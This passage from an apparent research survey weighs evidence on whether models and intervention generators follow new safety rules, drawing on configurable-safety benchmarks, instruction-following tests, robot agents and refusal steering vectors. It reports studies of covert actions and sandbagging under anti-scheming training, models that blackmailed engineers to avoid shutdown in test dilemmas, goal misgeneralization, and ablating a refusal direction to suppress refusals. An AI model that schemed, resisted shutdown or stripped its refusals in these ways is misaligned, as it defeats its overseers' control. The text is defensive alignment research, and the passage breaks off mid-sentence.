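CoSAlign scores 28% lower on unseen configurations than on seen ones. This drop alone does not show a failure to generalize, because the unseen configurations are harder even for the standard model, which trained on neither set and whose score falls by half. CoSAlign improves on the standard model by 0.226 on seen configurations and 0.202 on unseen ones, so the gain on unseen configurations is 89% as large. When CoSAlign is compared with the five-example version instead, the gain is 80% as large. These percentages are not transfer ratios, because Zhang and colleagues did not train a comparison model on the missing categories.

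General permissiveness cannot explain the gain, since the model without safety training answered far more freely and scored below zero. But the result is limited evidence about refusal, because all three held-out configurations allow something new: drugs in one, sexual content in another, and both weapons and violence in the third. The standard model was already inclined to refuse these subjects, and the new rule specified when it should answer instead.

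Only 120 of the 1,200 prompts for these configurations ask solely for content from a held-out category that the configuration disallows. Zhang and colleagues report that the trained model rarely produced disallowed content from held-out categories, but that may only reflect Llama's original safety training. The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn to apply new permissions, but weaker evidence that it can learn to refuse requests it would otherwise fulfill.

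#### A test written by people

A separate benchmark, CoSApien, comes closer to testing new prohibitions. Red-teaming specialists, who probe models for harmful behavior, wrote five realistic configurations with 40 prompts each. One, for a game studio, allows blood and dead bodies but forbids severed limbs. Another, for a publisher serving Arab and Islamic regions, forbids alcoholic drinks, which have no category of their own in the training taxonomy.

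In one published example, the prompt asks for a story about a character who opens a bar. The CoSAlign model follows the safety rules without refusing, by writing about a bar that serves juice, coffee and tea. Another model, given the same rules and five examples, breaks them by having its hero serve beer and wine.

Across all 200 prompts, CoSAlign scored 0.597 based on a human annotator's ratings, compared with 0.363 for the model with five examples. CoSAlign's replies were helpful and safe 77% of the time and helpful but unsafe 8% of the time. The comparison model started from a different version of Llama, which might explain some of the difference, though the two versions scored almost equally on the larger test when both had five examples. Both models had the most trouble with requests they should only partly fulfill, but there were just 21 of these, and one person rated everything.

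#### Later work on configurable safety

To obey a new configuration, a model must recognize what violates it. Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) report in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* that existing models and safety classifiers often fail to do this. They attribute this partly to training on a fixed set of policies, which they say makes classifiers too conservative under new ones.

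Jiang and colleagues varied the policies but kept real conversations. For each conversation, a reasoning model invented one new category that the conversation violated and another that it did not. Adding the violated category to the policy changed the correct label to "unsafe". They also created stricter and looser versions of the same rule. Language models were unreliable at writing these versions, so the researchers kept a pair only if nearly everything that violated the looser version also violated the stricter one. They checked 100 of the remaining pairs by hand and found that in 85% the version meant to be stricter was stricter.

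The resulting model judges replies and can supply the reward for training another model. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 94.6% on CoSApien but only 75.8% on DynaBench, another test with changing policies. Judging compliance with a new policy is still difficult in some settings, and a model trained with such a judge would learn the judge's errors.

*Beyond Static Alignment* (2026) presents a system that reasons through a hierarchy of risk categories before replying. It also describes an earlier system by Si and colleagues that uses special tokens to switch among three trained safety modes. These tokens select a mode efficiently but cannot describe a new one, so held-out safety targets need descriptions in ordinary language.

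### New constraints on format and wording

Honesty and refusal are hard to score automatically, so the cleanest measurements of rule-following come from constraints that a short program can check. IFEval, a widely used benchmark, has 25 types of constraints, such as using certain keywords or staying under a word limit. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, a benchmark with 58 new types. One requires twice as many declarative sentences as questions, and another requires every Nth word to be in French.

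Many models, some with only 2 billion parameters, scored above 80% on IFEval, but in mid-2025 leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to the familiar constraints. But difficulty must account for part of the gap, because they deliberately chose challenging constraints for IFBench. Writing every fifth word in French, for example, is harder than including a keyword.

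To narrow the gap, they wrote 29 more training constraints, none of them in IFBench, and combined them with the IFEval types. A program rewarded the model for each constraint it met. The new test constraints require skills that also appear in training, such as counting, copying and formatting, so most of them are new targets from trained families. The table shows scores for one 8-billion-parameter model. AlpacaEval 2 measures the general quality of its replies.

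| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Reward for meeting constraints | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Reward for constraints and general quality | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The constraint reward considerably improved performance on new constraints but lowered general quality. One prompt contained a problem about the most profitable price for a potted flower and required certain keywords and highlighted sections in the answer. The model repeated the keywords in bold and never solved the problem. When Pyatkin and colleagues also rewarded general quality, they recovered most of the lost quality but lost most of the gain on new constraints. Part of that gain had apparently come from prioritizing the constraint over the user's question. A generator could fail in the same way by producing honest but unhelpful replies.

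Putting several constraints in one training prompt improved results on new constraints, as did training on a larger variety of constraints. Success on familiar constraints did not reliably predict success on new ones. In a comparison on the same prompts, reinforcement learning beat DPO by 10 points on IFEval but by only 1.3 points on IFBench. Performance also fell when a familiar rule used new numbers. A model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested on limits of 1 to 20 did worse than one trained on the tested range. Training on a wider range that included the test values removed the problem.

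IFBench contains no rule that resembles safety refusal. *LIFT* (2026) classifies IFBench's constraints as global, and a program can check them without judging whether a request is harmful or what the model believes. If models struggle to follow new rules this explicit, their success on familiar safety rules gives little reason to expect success on new safety rules.

### Written principles and new situations

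Developers can also train a model on written principles and then remove the text, so the model has to recall the principles and apply them in situations it did not see in training. Usually only the situation is new, because the principle was part of training.

#### Training against covert actions

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models to reason about a written specification that forbids covert actions and deception. The researchers used covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately underperforming on a test, as a measurable stand-in for scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. Across 26 evaluations unlike the training tasks, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%.

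This is strong generalization across situations, and the target is close to honesty. But the specification named the target, so the result belongs on the top rung of the ladder, where the descriptions are familiar and the prompts are new.

The models may also have behaved better because they recognized the tests. They often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being evaluated, and the researchers found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions. The researchers could not rule out that recognition explains part of the drop, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. If training had only changed how often o3 noticed a test, o3 would have had to notice the test and then behave well in about 97% of the cases where it previously acted covertly.

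A generator could create the same confusion. Sentences like "Never deceive your developers" appear in discussions of safety testing, so an intervention built from one might make the model more likely to treat its situation as a test. A tester who sees fewer lies would need to check whether the effect persists when the model treats the situation as real.

#### Midtraining on a specification

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) introduced model spec midtraining. Between pretraining and fine-tuning, developers train a model on documents that explain how it should behave and why. They then fine-tune it on examples of some of that behavior, hoping it will follow the documents in other cases.

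*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) re-evaluated the models that Li and colleagues released. The test places a model in fictional dilemmas, like those in which earlier models blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown, and counts how often the model acts against its developers' intentions.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 67% | 51% |
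| Alignment fine-tuning | 48% | 14% |
| Midtraining and alignment fine-tuning | 3% | 11% |

The published effect therefore holds up, though it is large for one model and small for the other. It is also fragile. When Baines and colleagues retrained the Qwen2.5 model with 2% of its fine-tuning examples reversed, the rate of misaligned actions rose from 6% to 31%. With 20% reversed, it reached 67%, the same as with instruction tuning alone. Midtraining still helped with 2% reversed, as the rate without it was 65%.

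Another of their tests separates two ways in which documents can change a model. Li and colleagues had written documents that link a liking for cream cheese either to affordability or to America, and then fine-tuned models to favor cream cheese. If the documents determine what the model learns from fine-tuning, the combination should have more effect than the two stages separately:

(both − fine-tuning only) − (documents only − neither) > 0.

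If the documents add 10 points to a model's pro-America score whether or not fine-tuning follows, the difference is zero, and the model has simply learned from the documents to be pro-America. Across six models and two values, Baines and colleagues found a clearly positive difference in six of twelve cases, a marginal difference in one, and none in five. The same subtraction would help with generators, since it separates the effect of a description from a benefit that would have appeared anyway.

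#### Rules without demonstrations

Baines and colleagues also designed an experiment with new rules. In an invented world, a model assigns crews to trading ships under a charter with seven clauses. The midtraining documents cover all seven, but fine-tuning demonstrates only five. The models fully learned those five whether or not they had trained on the documents.

On the two remaining clauses, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in the 110-billion-parameter GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Even these gains depended partly on demonstrations. The documents included worked cases, and the gains shrank when the experimenters replaced those for the two clauses with general descriptions.

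Fine-tuning can weaken a rule that it does not demonstrate. Baines and colleagues invented a programming language, "Python 4", with eight special rules, and demonstrated four of them in fine-tuning. In the largest model, use of the demonstrated rules rose from 76% to 91%, while use of the other four fell from 75% to 50%. The training solutions did not use those other four rules, and the model may have learned to leave them out as part of the style. Similarly, safety examples that demonstrate refusal but never correct the user might make a model less likely to follow a rule about correcting users.

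The experiment also shows why a model's own statements are weak evidence of how it will behave. After fine-tuning on examples in which the charter favored the cheapest crew, the charter-trained model followed the charter 90% of the time when the charter and cost conflicted. Changing 164 of the 8,192 examples to favor the cheapest crew over the charter reduced this to 13%. In conversation, the two versions showed about equal knowledge and endorsement of the charter. Some models trained by reinforcement learning quoted the charter in their reasoning and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

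Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once. Pretraining also gives language models a lot of information about honesty but none about this charter, whose rules were invented. The 53% therefore doesn't predict how well a model would follow a rule about honesty, but it does show that a description of a rule and examples of related rules being applied are not always enough for a model to follow it.

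Other results on midtraining disagree. Baines and colleagues report that Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026) improved behavior on held-out agent tests by training on documents about a constitution, a written statement of a model's principles, and that the effect could survive reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), effects tended to disappear after the model learned to reason at length. On realistic chat and agent tests, its models scored about the same whether their documents portrayed aligned or misaligned AI. The difference may come from the documents, the models or the later training, which no shared experiment has yet separated.

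### From reading a rule to compressing it

The lessons about training data should also apply to generators. Wei and colleagues and Pyatkin and colleagues both found that training on more varied descriptions helps models handle new ones. CoSAlign's results suggest that training data should pair each prompt with rules that require opposite replies. Few generator datasets do this.

The success rates are harder to carry over to a generator, because an instruction-following model can attend to the full description at every token. With the game studio's rules in the prompt, its attention layers can compare a planned sentence with the clauses about blood and severed limbs. A generator must convert the whole text into a vector or a set of weights, and if it does not receive the user's request, that output must work for every request. The conversion could easily drop an exception that the training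 targets never required.

Castillo and colleagues' Mancelle-3B lies between these designs. The model attends to its control channel at every position while writing, but a description must first be converted into settings for 844 units. If no combination of units distinguishes a battlefield with blood from one with severed limbs, the channel cannot convey the studio's rule.

Adapters may face a related limit. Zhang and colleagues repeated CoSAlign with a low-rank adapter instead of full fine-tuning, still with the configuration in the prompt. The adapter scored 0.192 on unseen configurations, compared with 0.293 for full fine-tuning and 0.091 for the standard model, so it achieved about half the gain. They conclude that following safety configurations probably requires changing many parameters in a model of this size. A generated adapter has to encode both the rule and the ability to apply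 it, although it handles only one rule at a time.

Compression also has an advantage. Castillo and colleagues explain the weakness of prompts by treating a model's next word as a mixture over possible sources of the text. Applied to behaviors b, this gives

p(word | text) = Σ p(word | text, b) · p(b | text).

Anyone who adds text can change p(b | text), the model's probability that a safety rule applies. Suppose the model begins a refusal 95% of the time if the rule applies and 5% of the time if it does not. At a probability of 0.9, it refuses 86% of the time, and if a user's argument lowers the probability to 0.5, it refuses 50% of the time. A generated intervention stays in place whatever the user writes, though later layers can still counteract it. Prompts beat HyperSteer on new concepts, but that comparison did not include users trying to undo the instruction.

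A developer could use CoSAlign to measure how much performance is lost when a safety configuration is compressed into an intervention. The CoSAlign-trained model would answer prompts under many configurations, and a generator would learn to produce interventions that give the standard model the same behavior, using only the configuration as input. Both training sets would exclude weapons, drugs and sexual content. If the prompted model still scored 0.293 on those categories and the generated interventions scored far lower, despite matching it on the trained categories, the generator would be losing information about new rules that a model can use when they are in its prompt.

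## Goal-conditioned agents given goals they were not trained on

A goal-conditioned agent receives a goal along with its observations and acts to achieve it. Its policy is π(a | s, g), the probability of taking action a in state s when the goal is g. The goal can be a position on a table, a picture of the desired result or a written instruction. A generator's description plays the same role as g, but goals are much easier to vary and score than safety behaviors. For example, an experimenter can move a goal just outside the training range and count how often a robot arm reaches it. Agents often reach such goals, though less reliably than familiar ones. Their failures also show how a system can seem to follow a goal while pursuing something else or ignoring the goal.

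### New positions and new kinds of goal

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?*, express each goal as a position. The agent's reward is

r(s, a, g) = 1 if ‖φ(s) − g‖² ≤ δ, and 0 otherwise,

where φ(s) is the current position of, say, a box, and δ sets the tolerance. Any point on the table can serve as g, so an agent can face a new goal without facing a new kind of goal. "Keep the box upright" would be a new kind, because it concerns the box's orientation, which φ leaves out. No value of g can express it.

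New goal positions are sometimes easy to reach because one rule covers them all. Suppose an agent on a flat plane can move up to one unit per step in each dimension. Its best action is always g − s, the goal position minus its current position, capped at one unit in each dimension. Yang and colleagues trained agents on data concentrated in the upper half of a circle and tested them on the full circle and on one twice as large. An agent that imitated clean expert data generalized well to the new goals, but with noisy data it copied the noise and failed. An agent trained on clean expert data with CQL+HER, a method that avoids actions unlike those in its data, stayed in the upper half.

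The main experiment had 26 tasks in which a simulated robot arm or hand moved itself or an object to a target. Nine tasks used the same range of positions as training, and the other 17 changed where the object started, where it had to go, or both. For example, agents trained only on the right side of a table had to push a box to the left side. The table gives average success rates.

| Method | Trained range | New positions |
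|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 59.5% | 21.7% |
| CQL+HER | 68.7% | 46.5% |
| GOAT | 90.3% | 67.9% |

GOAT, the method Yang and colleagues propose, also imitates stored actions, but it treats a trajectory that missed its goal as a demonstration of how to reach the place where it ended. This relabeling alone raised plain imitation's success on new positions from 21.7% to 28.8%. Giving more weight to actions that turned out better than expected raised it to 53.1%. The training method therefore mattered as much as the distance to the new goals, though distance still had a large effect. When an object had to slide farther than in training, GOAT's success fell from 76.9% to 29.0%.

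Yang and colleagues also prove a bound on the loss in expected return. The bound grows with a measure of the difference between the training and test distributions of states and goals. If the two distributions do not overlap, this measure reaches its maximum and the bound exceeds any possible loss. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing for a goal region that training never covered, although GOAT reached about two-thirds of the new positions in practice.

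Two well-known experiments from 2021, now mainly of historical interest, tested new instructions and new games. BC-Z, a robot system that Jang and colleagues trained on about 100 tasks, carried out 24 unseen instructions with an average success rate of 44%. Many of these instructions paired familiar actions and objects in new ways, so they belong on the combination rung of the ladder of held-out tests. DeepMind's XLand agents, trained on a huge number of generated games, earned rewards in held-out games such as hide and seek. Those games were built from simple conditions that also appeared in training, such as being near a certain object.

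### Behavioral foundation models

More recent agents accept any reward function as a goal, so "jump" and "raise both arms" can be goals for the same system. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) uses the term "behavioral foundation model" for an agent that does zero-shot reinforcement learning for a broad family of rewards in one fixed environment. Many such models use forward-backward representations or successor features, so a vector z computed from the reward selects the policy.

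In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) built Meta Motivo, which controls a simulated human body. They trained it with 8,902 motion-capture recordings and an extra loss that keeps its movements close to the recorded ones. The table compares it with agents trained separately on each test task.

| Test | Meta Motivo | Agents trained on the task |
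|---|---|---|
| Following 990 held-out recordings | 83% success | 94% success |
| Reaching 50 poses | 48% success | 98% success |
| Maximizing 45 rewards | Average return of 152 | Average return of 250 |

Meta Motivo also followed 83% of its training recordings, so new recordings from the same collection were no harder than familiar ones. Relative to the specialized agents, it did worse on rewards, reaching 61% of their score, while a larger version reached 72%. These percentages are not transfer ratios because they do not subtract the score of an agent without a goal. Tirinzoni and colleagues report that the model struggles with tasks far from its recordings, such as movements on the ground.

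The reward scores understate how well Meta Motivo did what people wanted. Fifty human evaluators found that it and the specialized agents solved the reward tasks about equally often, and in 83% of cases they judged Meta Motivo's movements more human-like. The rewards did not score natural movement, but training on the recordings encouraged it. Prior knowledge can similarly help a generator when a description leaves something out, if that knowledge matches what the user meant.

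The October 2026 results are much lower on *OGBench* (2024), a harder benchmark for agents that learn to reach goals from stored data. In *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026) tested five kinds of learned features on nine OGBench tasks involving mazes and objects. When the agents used least squares to fit z to the reward, average success ranged from 13.0% to 40.8%, depending on the features.

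Least squares treats every state in the data equally. If only a few states satisfy the goal, a fit can be accurate on average and still give those states a low predicted reward. Tu and colleagues therefore adjust z after the least-squares fit by minimizing

log Σ_G exp(−φ(s)·z) + log Σ_N exp(φ(s)·z) + λ·E[(φ(s)·z − φ(s)·z₀)²].

Here G contains the high-reward states, N contains the others, and z₀ is the least-squares solution. The first two terms raise the lowest predictions in G and reduce the highest in N. The third keeps the predictions close to the original fit. With this change, the averages rose to between 18.0% and 45.3%.

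Adjusting z did not require retraining, so the agents already had better policies than the ones least squares selected. In one maze, an agent with 500 learned features succeeded 9.2% of the time with least squares and 79.6% with the adjusted z. A generator might likewise produce a poor intervention for "answer honestly" even though it could produce a better one.

With the same kind of features, the adjusted agents averaged 39.1%, and agents trained directly to reach goals averaged 37.7%. Agents that accept general rewards therefore no longer perform worse on average on these tasks. However, *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) notes that some of the methods still require designers to choose a class of rewards or policies before training. Bagot (2026), in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, points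 out that the agent normally receives a new goal as a dataset of states and their rewards. If the reward exists only as a user's reactions, the agent has to act and collect those reactions first.

### Pursuing something that accompanied the goal

In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level, avoids monsters and obstacles, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on varied levels that always had the coin at the right end. When they then placed the coin at random, the agent still avoided the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

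This agent received no goal as input, so the experiment tested it on new coin positions rather than a new goal. Moving right and reaching the coin had earned the same reward throughout training, and the experiment showed that the agent had learned to move right. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The agent ran through the wall all 114 times it reached it, so touching the wall was not its goal either.

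Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which an agent earns little reward in new conditions because it competently pursues a different objective. One way to distinguish it from incompetence is to compare the probability that the agent was maximizing some reward with the probability that it was following an arbitrary policy. In a small grid world, this comparison gave a probability of over 99.9% that an agent was maximizing some reward when it walked to the goal's old location. For an agent that got stuck when its starting point changed, that probability was about 7%.

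The CoinRun agent also had a critic, a component that estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were highest near the end wall, and the coin's presence made no clear difference to them. Yet the agent ran straight past the wall. Two of the agent's components had learned different substitutes for the coin, so anyone using the critic's estimates to predict the agent's behavior would have been wrong.

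Goal misgeneralization became much less common when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes another agent that learned to pursue the coin by continuing to train in the test levels without reward information. Because it trained in those levels, its success was not strictly zero-shot.

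Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in a maze and widened the corner region where the cheese could appear, but the agent relied on location until that region was quite large. In another maze, they trained an agent to find a yellow line and then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 cases. Both color and shape had identified the target during training, and the agent had learned to rely mostly on color.

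A generator asked for honesty could fail in an analogous way by producing an intervention that causes a behavior that usually accompanied honesty in training, although no one has shown this failure in a generator. For example, if honest replies in the training data often corrected a mistaken user, the generator might make the model contradict users in general, including those who are right. If the user were wrong in every test question, this intervention could get a perfect honesty score, just as "move right" succeeded whenever the coin was on the right. Questions from users with correct beliefs would reveal the difference. The 2% figure gives some hope that including a modest number of these questions in training could help, although language models may need a very different share.

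### Ignoring the instruction

Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. Developers often test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks on which many models score above 90%. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks match the training tasks except for tiny changes in where objects start. When the researchers replaced the instruction with a string such as "xxx", the robot still picked up the salad dressing and put it in the basket. When they removed the salad dressing, the robot reached for where the bottle usually stood.

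*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that this failure can look like good language understanding. Rewording the instructions lowered the success rate of one model, OpenVLA-OFT, only from 97.1% to 81.5%. But leaving the instruction blank barely changed its score on a set of tasks that involve picking up different objects. When Fei and colleagues changed the target within the same scene, for example from alphabet soup to tomato sauce, success fell nearly to zero, and the robot tended to carry out the original task.

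The instruction matters more when the scene does not reveal the task. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every instruction with a generic command such as "do something". Its system still succeeded on 79.0%, 96.2% and 69.4% of the trials in three LIBERO task sets, but on only 5.4% in the fourth, LIBERO Goal.

*LangForce* (2026) explains this as a vision shortcut. The relevant quantity is the conditional entropy of the instruction ℓ given the image v,

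H(ℓ | v) = −Σ p(v, ℓ) log₂ p(ℓ | v),

which measures how uncertain the instruction remains after one sees the scene. If every training scene has its own instruction, the entropy is zero, and a model can minimize its training error without reading the instruction. If each scene comes with ten equally likely instructions, the entropy is about 3.3 bits, and the model has to read the instruction to know what to do. Scenes in LIBERO Goal are ambiguous in this way.

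A model can also follow some instructions and consistently fail at others. In *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (June 2026), Chan and Kao placed four blocks around a bowl and told a real robot which one to put in it. Over 40 trials that cycled through four commands, the policy π0-FAST always took a wrong block when told to move the green cube or the blue rectangular block. Random choice among four blocks would succeed about a quarter of the time, so the policy probably had a consistent bias toward the wrong ones.

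The robot could pick up the right blocks. π0-FAST writes each short movement as a sequence of tokens, and the early tokens set its general direction. Chan and Kao replaced the first two with tokens for a movement toward the correct block and let the policy complete the sequence. Success on both commands rose to 100%, with intervention in less than 25% of the tokens. Because the experimenters supplied the correct direction, this result does not show that the policy understood the command, but it does show that the failure lay in choosing the target rather than grasping it. In tests of generators, a fitted intervention can likewise separate a failure to choose the target from an inability to produce it.

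Some models do use their instructions. Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026), in *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, studied four models that navigate buildings. They blurred images, deleted words or replaced them with antonyms, and measured how far the predicted route moved. Instructions, current images and remembered images all affected the route. The task may explain the difference from LIBERO, since a view of a hallway usually does not reveal the destination. Still, people had marked as relevant only about 40–60% of the image areas that most affected the models.

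The closest analogy involves generators that read both the description and the prompt. Suppose the training data pairs "refuse harmful requests" only with harmful prompts and other descriptions only with harmless ones. The generator could learn to produce a refusal vector whenever the prompt is harmful, whatever the description says. Given a description of honesty, it would produce much the same intervention as for a blank description. Its honesty score might even rise if that default intervention made the model more cautious. CoSAlign and Compliance2LoRA reduce this risk by training on the same prompt with rules that require different replies, which keeps the description informative. A tester can check for this problem by swapping descriptions while keeping the prompts fixed.

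### Familiar parts in a new combination

Zhou and colleagues tested a robot that reliably performed two separate tasks, putting a bowl on a stove and turning the stove on. When one instruction asked for both in that order, the robot consistently failed to combine them and instead repeated fragments of familiar movements.

OGBench contains manipulation tasks that, according to *HDFlow* (2026), test sequential and combinatorial generalization. In Tu and colleagues' results, agents with one type of feature succeeded in 55.9% of trials with one cube but only 2.1% with two. If handling two cubes were equivalent to two independent attempts at the one-cube task, they would have succeeded in both about 31% of the time. Agents with another type of feature succeeded in 82.0% of trials with one cube and 25.6% with two, compared with an expected 67% for two. This comparison is rough because a second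 cube also makes the task longer and gets in the way, but the gap is large for both types of feature.

Fei and colleagues propose a measure of whether two changes to a task are harder together than their separate effects suggest. It is the covariance between the two changes among successful trials, and it is zero when

(success with both) × (success with neither) = (success with the first) × (success with the second).

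If a robot succeeds 90% of the time normally, 60% with a new camera angle and 70% with a reworded instruction, the equation predicts 47% with both changes. A measured rate of 20% would mean that combining the changes adds difficulty beyond their separate effects. A tester could make the same comparison using the share of honest replies when the description also asks for brevity, a new language, or both.

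A generator could fail in a similar way when a description asks for both honesty and refusal. Suppose a user requests instructions for making a poison. An honest refusal would not lie about the reason. A generator that had learned the two behaviors separately might make the model reply that it has never heard of the poison. A safety test would count this reply as a refusal, and a separate test of honesty on factual questions would not detect the lie. This example is hypothetical, and Compliance2LoRA's results with unseen pairs of policies show that generators do not fail at every new combination.

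### Where the analogy breaks

In the robot experiments, researchers could use a camera or simulator to check directly whether the box reached the target, without knowing what the agent believed. Honesty depends on the model's beliefs, so the same kinds of failure would be harder to notice in a language model.

The comparison with these agents is too pessimistic in one respect, because language models already represent honesty and refusal. The CoinRun agent had to learn the value of a coin from its rewards, and a robot given a new kind of goal may need skills it has never acquired. A generator's task may therefore be closer to reaching a new position than to learning a new kind of goal.

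However, the vision-language-action models often ignored a request for tomato sauce, even though they were built from models pretrained on images and text with plenty of information about such objects. They probably learned to succeed without using that knowledge because their training scenes gave away the instruction. Makowski and colleagues found that their navigation models retained concepts from pretraining and that steering could activate them. They also built steering vectors for abstract behaviors, which improved navigation in unfamiliar real-world settings without retraining. A generator could likewise leave a model's knowledge of honesty unused because the generator's training never required it.

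The baselines also differ. A robot that ignores a newly named target usually fails, so its score drops toward zero. But a language model is often honest and refuses many harmful requests without any steering, so a generator that ignores the description and barely changes the model could still get a high raw score.

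## Refusal and honesty measured with interventions fitted to them

Researchers can judge how hard a safety target is for a generator by fitting an intervention to examples of that target and measuring how well it works. If a steering vector built from hundreds of honest and dishonest replies barely changes a model's honesty, a generator that outputs vectors of the same form has little effect to reproduce, however well it uses the target's description.

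A fitted result is still not a strict upper bound on what a generator can achieve. On the AxBench labels, LoReFT, whose edit varies with the activation, clearly beat the constant vectors of ReFT-r1, although both were fitted to examples. A generator that outputs an adapter or takes the prompt as input may likewise beat a fitted vector. Training on thousands of targets may also help the generator, because the noise in any one set of examples then matters less.

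Fitted interventions easily switch safety refusal on and off in two small models, but refusal in general is much harder to control. A fitted adapter has changed honesty, but it also changed many answers unrelated to it.

### One direction for safety refusal

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction in a model's activations controls refusal. In October 2026, Wang and colleagues repeated the two tests behind that claim with up to five directions. Adding the direction should make the model refuse prompts that it would normally answer, and removing it should make the model answer prompts that it would normally refuse. For a direction v of length 1, removal (called ablation) replaces the activation h with

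h − (h·v)v,

which has no component along v. With several directions, the same operation removes everything in their span.

To find directions for safety refusal, they paired 200 harmful prompts with harmless ones and took the difference in last-token activations for each pair. They then used three standard methods to extract one, two, three or five directions from these differences. They scored each intervention by the share of replies that showed the intended change and stayed coherent. They say a behavior has steering dimension t if the score rises with each added direction up to t and then levels off.

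Safety refusal was one-dimensional in both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. Adding one direction worked almost as well as adding five. Removing one direction suppressed refusal of harmful requests, even when the prompt also told the model to decline them. All three extraction methods found an effective direction in Qwen, and two did in Llama. The directions were distinct, which should help a generator because more than one direction would be correct.

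However, Wang and colleagues tested adding a direction on 50 harmless questions and counted each coherent refusal as a success, so a model gets a perfect score by coherently refusing all of them. This score doesn't measure the kind of safety refusal a developer would want. The experiment shows that adding a constant vector can make a model refuse, but not that any vector can increase refusal of harmful requests alone, which the earlier argument about constant vectors gives reason to doubt.

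### Two meanings of "refuse"

For refusal in general, Wang and colleagues paired a refusing reply with a helpful reply to each of 200 harmless questions and took the difference between the activations at the end of the two replies. They tested removal in four settings: harmful requests alone, harmful requests with an instruction to decline harmful ones, harmful requests with an instruction to refuse everything, and harmless requests with an instruction to refuse everything.

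Even five directions did not give reliable control. In Llama, the effect of adding directions largely leveled off at three, and removing them was ineffective in all four settings. In Qwen, removing them changed refusals but also made much of the text incoherent. Removing the directions for safety refusal barely reduced the refusals that came from an instruction to refuse everything.

Some of this contrast may come from where the directions were extracted. The safety directions come from the end of the prompt, just before the model answers, while the general directions come from the end of a finished reply, where the activations also reflect the wording of the refusal. Extracting both at the same point would show how much of the difference comes from the behavior itself.

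The result still matters for anyone who writes descriptions, because a generator given only the word "refuse" could target either of two behaviors. "Refuse harmful requests" describes a behavior that safety training has already built into most chat models, so the generator only has to trigger it. "Refuse questions about our competitors' products" requires the model to decline harmless requests, and the safety direction may do little to produce that behavior.

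The usual AxBench-style training data contains replies to ordinary instructions with and without a concept. If a developer added "refuse" to such a set, the examples would contrast refusals of harmless requests with helpful answers, the contrast that failed to yield a controllable direction. To teach safety refusal, the developer would also need harmful prompts in the data.

### Multiple choice and free writing

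A fitted vector can also pass one kind of refusal test and fail another. Raj (*How Far Can You Steer?*, 2026) fitted difference-of-means vectors for seven behaviors in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using questions with two possible answers, one of which showed the behavior. On new questions of the same kind, the vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 12 percentage points, while random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

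Raj then had the models write free-form replies to 24 prompts for each of three behaviors, and a judge model rated how strongly each reply showed the behavior, from 0 to 4. The intervention strengths had been set earlier, at levels meant to keep the drop on each of three capability benchmarks to at most 3 percentage points.

| Behavior | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
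| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy changed as expected both when its vector was added and when it was subtracted. Subtracting the refusal vector reduced refusal, but adding it did not increase refusal. Adding and subtracting the hallucination vector raised the hallucination score by about the same amount, as one might expect if any disturbance made the models somewhat more likely to invent facts.

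The refusal result seems to conflict with that of Wang and colleagues, who induced refusal by adding one direction. Two differences could explain the conflict. Wang and colleagues chose the layer and strength that worked best for refusal, whereas Raj capped the strength to protect other abilities. Raj's vectors also came from the model choosing between two written answers, a different task from deciding how to begin a reply. The sample is small, and Raj did not check the judge's ratings against human ones. Raj also discarded seven sets of refusal replies because Llama 3.1 with the vector subtracted did not stop writing.

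These numbers can make the transfer ratio misleading. The fitted refusal vector changed the free-writing score by 2.51 − 2.62 = −0.11. If a generator lowered refusal by 0.22, its ratio would be −0.22/−0.11 = 2, which looks excellent. A tester therefore has to confirm that the fitted intervention works in the same kind of task before dividing by its gain.

### An honesty adapter built from two words

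Clark (2026), in *AntiPaSTO*, fitted an adapter to honesty without collecting any honest replies. The adapter has a setting α, which makes the model more honest at +1 and more dishonest at −1. Training works as follows:

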